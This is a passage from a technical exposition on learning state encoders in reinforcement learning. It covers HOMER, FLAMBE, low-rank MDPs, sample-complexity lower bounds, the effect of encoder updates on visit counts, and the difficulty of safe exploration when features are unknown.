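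The classifier's best possible output is

T(x′|x,a) / (T(x′|x,a) + ρ(x′)),

where T is the probability of the transition and ρ is the share of recorded transitions that end in x′, both measured between hidden states. Suppose going north from the dock always leads to square B, and a quarter of all recordings end in B. The output is then 1/1.25, or 0.8, for every image of B, whatever the light. The encoder can give all these images one code without making the classifier worse.

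Misra and colleagues show that other encoders can fail in such a loop. An encoder trained to predict the previous action may merge two states that the agent always enters by the same action. A policy can then earn the full reward for their shared code by always going to one of them, so the agent may never learn to reach the other.

An autoencoder can fail even in a two-state problem. Suppose each image has many random bits and one bit that shows the hidden state, and the code can store only one bit. If the agent is in the first state 80 percent of the time, a decoder without the state bit predicts it incorrectly 20 percent of the time. It predicts a missing random bit incorrectly half the time, so storing a random bit reduces the error more than storing the state bit.

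HOMER's guarantee is that, with high probability, it finds a policy for each hidden state that reaches it at least half as often as any policy can. The number of episodes required doesn't depend on how many different images exist. Ignoring logarithms, its largest term in N is

N⁸A⁴H/η³,

where A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps per episode, and η is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the least accessible state. Another term grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate encoders, so squaring that number only doubles the logarithm. For N = 16, four actions, 20 steps and η = ½, the term above is about 1.8 × 10¹⁴. This is a worst-case limit, and HOMER needed far less data in practice.

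Misra and colleagues tested HOMER on a combination lock with up to 100 steps and ten actions. At each step the agent could be in either of two good states, and random actions had a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of opening the longest lock. PPO with random network distillation solved locks of up to 25 steps but failed at 50 and 100 within 10 million episodes. HOMER solved every length. Its encoder merged the two good states at step 8. This was correct because both states happened to require the same action, so the states before and after them gave no way to tell them apart.

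### Which assumptions the lock satisfied

The lock suited the theory well. Each observation was produced by encoding the state and time step as a vector, adding Gaussian noise and rotating the result. A linear encoder could undo the rotation, so the candidate encoders included a suitable one. Every good state could also be reached half the time. The observations of different states overlapped slightly because Gaussian noise has no upper limit, but HOMER still succeeded.

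The condition that an image determines its state often fails with camera images. Rooms in Pitfall look alike, and the ordinary camera in Kim and colleagues' experiment couldn't show how hot the wax was. HOMER also assumes that at least one of the candidate encoders is correct, a condition called realizability. Nobody can check this in advance without knowing what a correct encoder looks like.

The proof also assumes that training always finds the best classifier and the best policy within their classes. In the experiment, neural networks trained in the usual way did well enough. But Misra and colleagues changed the loss function and trained separate classifiers for x and x′, so the experiment tests the general idea more than the exact algorithm in the proof.

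### Low-rank models

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *FLAMBE*, studied a more general model that allows different hidden causes to produce the same image. In a low-rank MDP, the probability of the next observation is

T(x′|x,a) = φ₁(x,a)μ₁(x′) + … + φ_d(x,a)μ_d(x′).

In the simplest case, the current observation and action select one of d hidden causes with probabilities φ₁ to φ_d, and the chosen cause i generates the next observation x′ with probability μᵢ(x′). The number d is called the rank. A block MDP's rank is at most its number of hidden states. However, Agarwal and colleagues prove that describing some rank-2 environments as block MDPs requires as many hidden states as there are observations.

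Their algorithm, also called FLAMBE, learns φ and μ while it explores without a reward. It aims to learn a model that predicts the next observation to within ε, on average, under every possible policy. The agent can then plan for any reward function without further data. A cost function would work too, so these features could serve both exploration and safety if somebody can specify the cost.

The sample bound, without logarithms and terms for the candidate functions, is

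d⁷K⁹H²²/ε¹⁰,

where K is the number of actions. For d = 16, K = 4, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is about 3 × 10⁵². The bound doesn't require every state to be reachable with some minimum probability, as HOMER's does. But the candidates must include the true φ and μ. Agarwal and colleagues prove that low rank without this assumption isn't enough for a guarantee independent of the number of states.

*Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2021) improved every part of the bound with an algorithm, REP-UCB, that uses the same kinds of computation. REP-UCB learns features, explores and optimizes the reward at the same time, whereas HOMER and FLAMBE first explore without a reward, one time step after another.

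### Good features can still leave a long search

Even an agent that receives good features at the start may have to search for a very long time. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, assume that a weighted sum of d given features predicts the value of every action, under every policy, to within δ. The total reward in an episode is at most 1. They prove that in some environments, any algorithm that comes within ½ of the best reward with probability 0.9 needs a number of episodes at least proportional to

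min(|S|, 2ᴴ, exp(dδ²/16)).

This number can grow exponentially with H when δ is at least of the order of √(H/d).

The proof uses a binary tree with a reward at one leaf. Each state gets a random feature vector of length close to 1. In many dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the inner product of any two is close to zero. At each level of the tree, only one state lies on the path to the reward. If the weights equal that state's feature vector, the weighted sum of features is about 1 for that state and about 0 for every other, which is very close to the correct values.

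But the features don't indicate which state holds the reward. A tree with 21 levels has 1,048,576 leaves, and an agent that tries them in random order needs about half a million episodes on average. Knowing the layout of the tree doesn't help, because only the location of the reward is unknown. If the leaf held a hazard instead, features could represent the danger almost perfectly and the agent would still have to run into it once to find it.

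In another version of the proof, a linear rule on the features picks the best action in every state, with a clear margin. The agent still needs a number of episodes at least proportional to min(2ᴴ, 2ᵈ) to come within ¼ of the best reward.

These results are consistent with the guarantee for FLAMBE. Du and colleagues note that a polynomial number of episodes suffices if the features predict the whole distribution over next states closely enough. Their hard cases require only that each transition probability is nearly right, and many small errors can add up to a large error in the distribution.

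### When only the encoder is missing

*Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) isolates the difficulty of learning the encoder. In its hardest case, the agent knows every hidden transition and reward beforehand, and it knows that the right encoder is among N candidates, but not which one it is. If the agent could see the hidden states, it would need no training episodes. Without them, it needs at least on the order of N/log N episodes to find a near-optimal policy. A classifier trained on labelled examples would need a number of examples that grows only with log N.

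The proof uses N trees with N leaves each. An episode starts in a random tree, and the agent gets a reward only at the leaf whose number matches the tree's. The observations give the leaf's number correctly but shift the tree's number by an unknown amount, which is the same in every episode. All the trees have the same shape, so only the reward can reveal the shift. Each episode ends at one leaf and therefore tests only one possible shift. With 1,024 trees, the agent may have to try nearly all 1,024 shifts.

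HOMER's bound still holds here because it grows with the number of hidden states, and this environment has up to N², or about a million. The theorem rules out an algorithm whose sample requirement depends only on how hard the hidden problem is and on the logarithm of the number of encoders.

Amortila and colleagues use this construction to sort assumptions about hidden states. Many assumptions about values are no longer enough once the agent has to learn the encoder. One is that states with the same optimal values can share a cell, which is the middle level in Li and colleagues' classification. The agent can't use such structure until it has a good encoder, and the structure is too weak to help it learn one. Whether bisimulation is enough is still an open question.

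Assumptions about transitions fare better, though not all of them suffice. Amortila and colleagues prove a positive result for environments with a single distribution μ over hidden states such that

T(s′|s,a) ≤ C·μ(s′)

for every transition. If C is small, samples from μ give reasonable coverage of everything that can happen next. C needn't exceed the number of hidden states or, in a low-rank model, the rank. The number of episodes then grows polynomially with C, A and H, and with the logarithms of the numbers of candidate encoders and candidate hidden models. It also contains a very small term, the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of hidden states.

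### Enough data but too much computation

An agent may have enough data to identify the encoder and still be unable to compute it in a reasonable time. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, compare exploration in block MDPs with regression, the task of predicting noisy labels that depend only on the hidden state. They prove that for any constant C, there is a family of block MDPs in which exploration takes at least

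(HAS log|Φ|)ᶜ

times as much computing time as regression, where S is the number of hidden states and |Φ| the number of candidate encoders. The theorem restricts how many samples the algorithms may use, and it depends on an unproven but plausible assumption from cryptography.

A simplified version of the proof shows why labels help. Each image contains a random list of bits and one extra bit. The environment computes the extra bit by combining the list with a secret key, adding the hidden state (0 or 1), and flipping the result with probability ½ − δ. All additions are modulo 2, so adding the same bit twice cancels it.

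A learner with a correct label for the hidden state can cancel the state, which leaves one noisy clue about the key. The clue is right with probability ½ + δ, or 51 percent of the time if δ is 0.01. An explorer has no label, but it can add two images from the same episode whose hidden states are related in a known way. This also cancels the state, but it combines the noise of both images, so the clue is right with probability ½ + 2δ², or 50.02 percent for the same δ. The cryptographic assumption is that finding the key takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ.

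Golowich and colleagues also prove, under a different cryptographic assumption, that a fast regression tool isn't enough to make learning fast, even when the agent receives rewards. In the hidden environment they construct, all fixed sequences of actions lead to the same distribution over hidden states, so the agent can't produce labels that are informative about those states. Learning therefore takes exponential time unless the tool's error is exponentially small.

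HOMER is consistent with this theorem because it assumes a more powerful tool, a classifier that compares observations from two successive steps instead of predicting a label from one. Golowich and colleagues conclude that some extension of this kind is necessary. They also list cases where ordinary regression is enough, including episodes with a single step, deterministic transitions, and recordings from earlier exploration that already cover the whole environment.

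The three negative results rule out a guarantee that relies only on good features or on easy prediction. But they concern the worst environments in a class, so they don't imply that learned encoders will fail in buildings, where ordinary camera images don't encrypt the robot's position and rooms usually differ in more than a number.

### Counts for cells that no longer exist

An agent that keeps training its encoder can also credit past visits to the wrong states. Suppose a robot has safely visited its dock 40 times, and images of the dock have the code 1011. After more training, the dock's code is 0011, while 1011 now stands for a landing the robot has never seen. If no visits have been recorded under 0011, the dock looks new, and the robot makes a few unnecessary visits to it. The landing is credited with the dock's 40 safe visits, so its exploration bonus is low and its chance of failure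 appears to be at most about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The survey by Echchahed and Castro distinguishes encoders trained before reinforcement learning begins from those trained alongside it. Freezing a pretrained encoder keeps the counts valid, but the encoder may then merge places unlike any in its training data, for example if it was trained in only one corridor. HOMER can freeze the encoder for each time step because its data already cover the states at that step.

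Slow updates reduce the problem but do not remove it. Tang and colleagues retrain their autoencoder at intervals on a pool of recent screens and keep the old counts in the table. Unit outputs that are already close to 0 or 1 hardly change during training, which helps keep the codes of familiar screens stable. Even so, if each update gives a random 1 percent of screens a new code, only about 37 percent keep their original code through 100 updates.

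Recounting solves the problem directly by storing the raw observations and encoding them again after each update. The new encoder can then separate places that the old one merged, which is impossible if the program stores only codes. Recounting takes a lot of memory and computation. Storing a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels for each of 50 million steps takes about 350 gigabytes. Keeping a random 1 percent would take less, but a place with ten visits would then have a 90 percent chance of disappearing. Keeping only recent screens also loses places the agent hasn't visited for a long time. The coin-flip method of Lobel and colleagues comes close to recounting, because each stored observation keeps its own random labels while the network's features change.

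Episodic counts, such as those in E3B, avoid the problem if the encoder changes only between episodes, but they leave no long-term record for estimating danger.

Amortila and colleagues use the most drastic remedy in O2L, a method that can turn any algorithm for visible states into one for images. It alternates between training an encoder and running the chosen algorithm for K episodes. The algorithm starts afresh with each new encoder, so it has no old counts to misread. They analyse a case in which the agent learns the true hidden states after each training episode, as it could in a simulator. After T rounds, the expected shortfall in reward is at most that of the original algorithm after K episodes with visible states, plus about

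(2K/T) · H log|Φ|.

Suppose K is 1,000, H is 20 and there are 1,000 candidate encoders. Reducing the second term to 0.1 takes about 2.8 million rounds, or 2.8 billion episodes, if we ignore further logarithmic factors. The bound may be loose, but it shows how many episodes repeated restarts could require.

For exploration, updating the encoder slowly is probably enough, because extra visits can correct many of the mistakes. A safety check needs a frozen encoder or a complete recount, since a single count carried over from another state can make an unvisited hazard look safe.

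### Safe exploration with unknown features

HOMER's guarantee conflicts with safety because it promises a policy for reaching every hidden state, including the stairwell. The robot would also fall many times before it learned that policy. Suppose it has one policy for each of the sixteen squares, and one of these reliably takes it to the square beside the stairwell. It picks that policy one time in sixteen and then moves towards the stairs one time in four. In 10,000 recordings, it would fall about 156 times.

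The constrained algorithms in the first section avoid this by starting from a policy known to be safe, but they assume that the agent sees its state. If the agent also has to learn the encoder, safe experience may not be enough to choose the right one. Suppose two candidate encoders agree on every image so far. The robot now sees a dark patch ahead, and one encoder gives it the same code as carpet while the other gives it a new code. Driving over more carpet can't show which encoder is right. The robot needs information about the patch itself, and it may have to drive onto the patch to get it.

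A cautious robot could keep every encoder that fits its data and act only when all of them imply that the action is safe. This works if the correct encoder is among the candidates and the robot can judge the danger of each code. But if the candidates are varied enough, almost every unfamiliar place will look unsafe under at least one of them, and the robot will never leave the area it started in. ActSafe and SOOPER use a model's uncertainty in a similar way, but when the encoder is also learned, that uncertainty must account for the encoder's mistakes about which states to merge.

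Recordings from elsewhere can replace some of the dangerous exploration. *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* includes a second algorithm, REP-LCB, that learns features from a fixed set of recordings. Its guarantee doesn't require the recordings to cover the whole environment, so they could leave out the stairwell if the policy we want to match never goes near it. The guarantee assumes a low-rank environment and suitable candidate features, and it doesn't establish whether a place outside the recordings is safe for the robot to enter.
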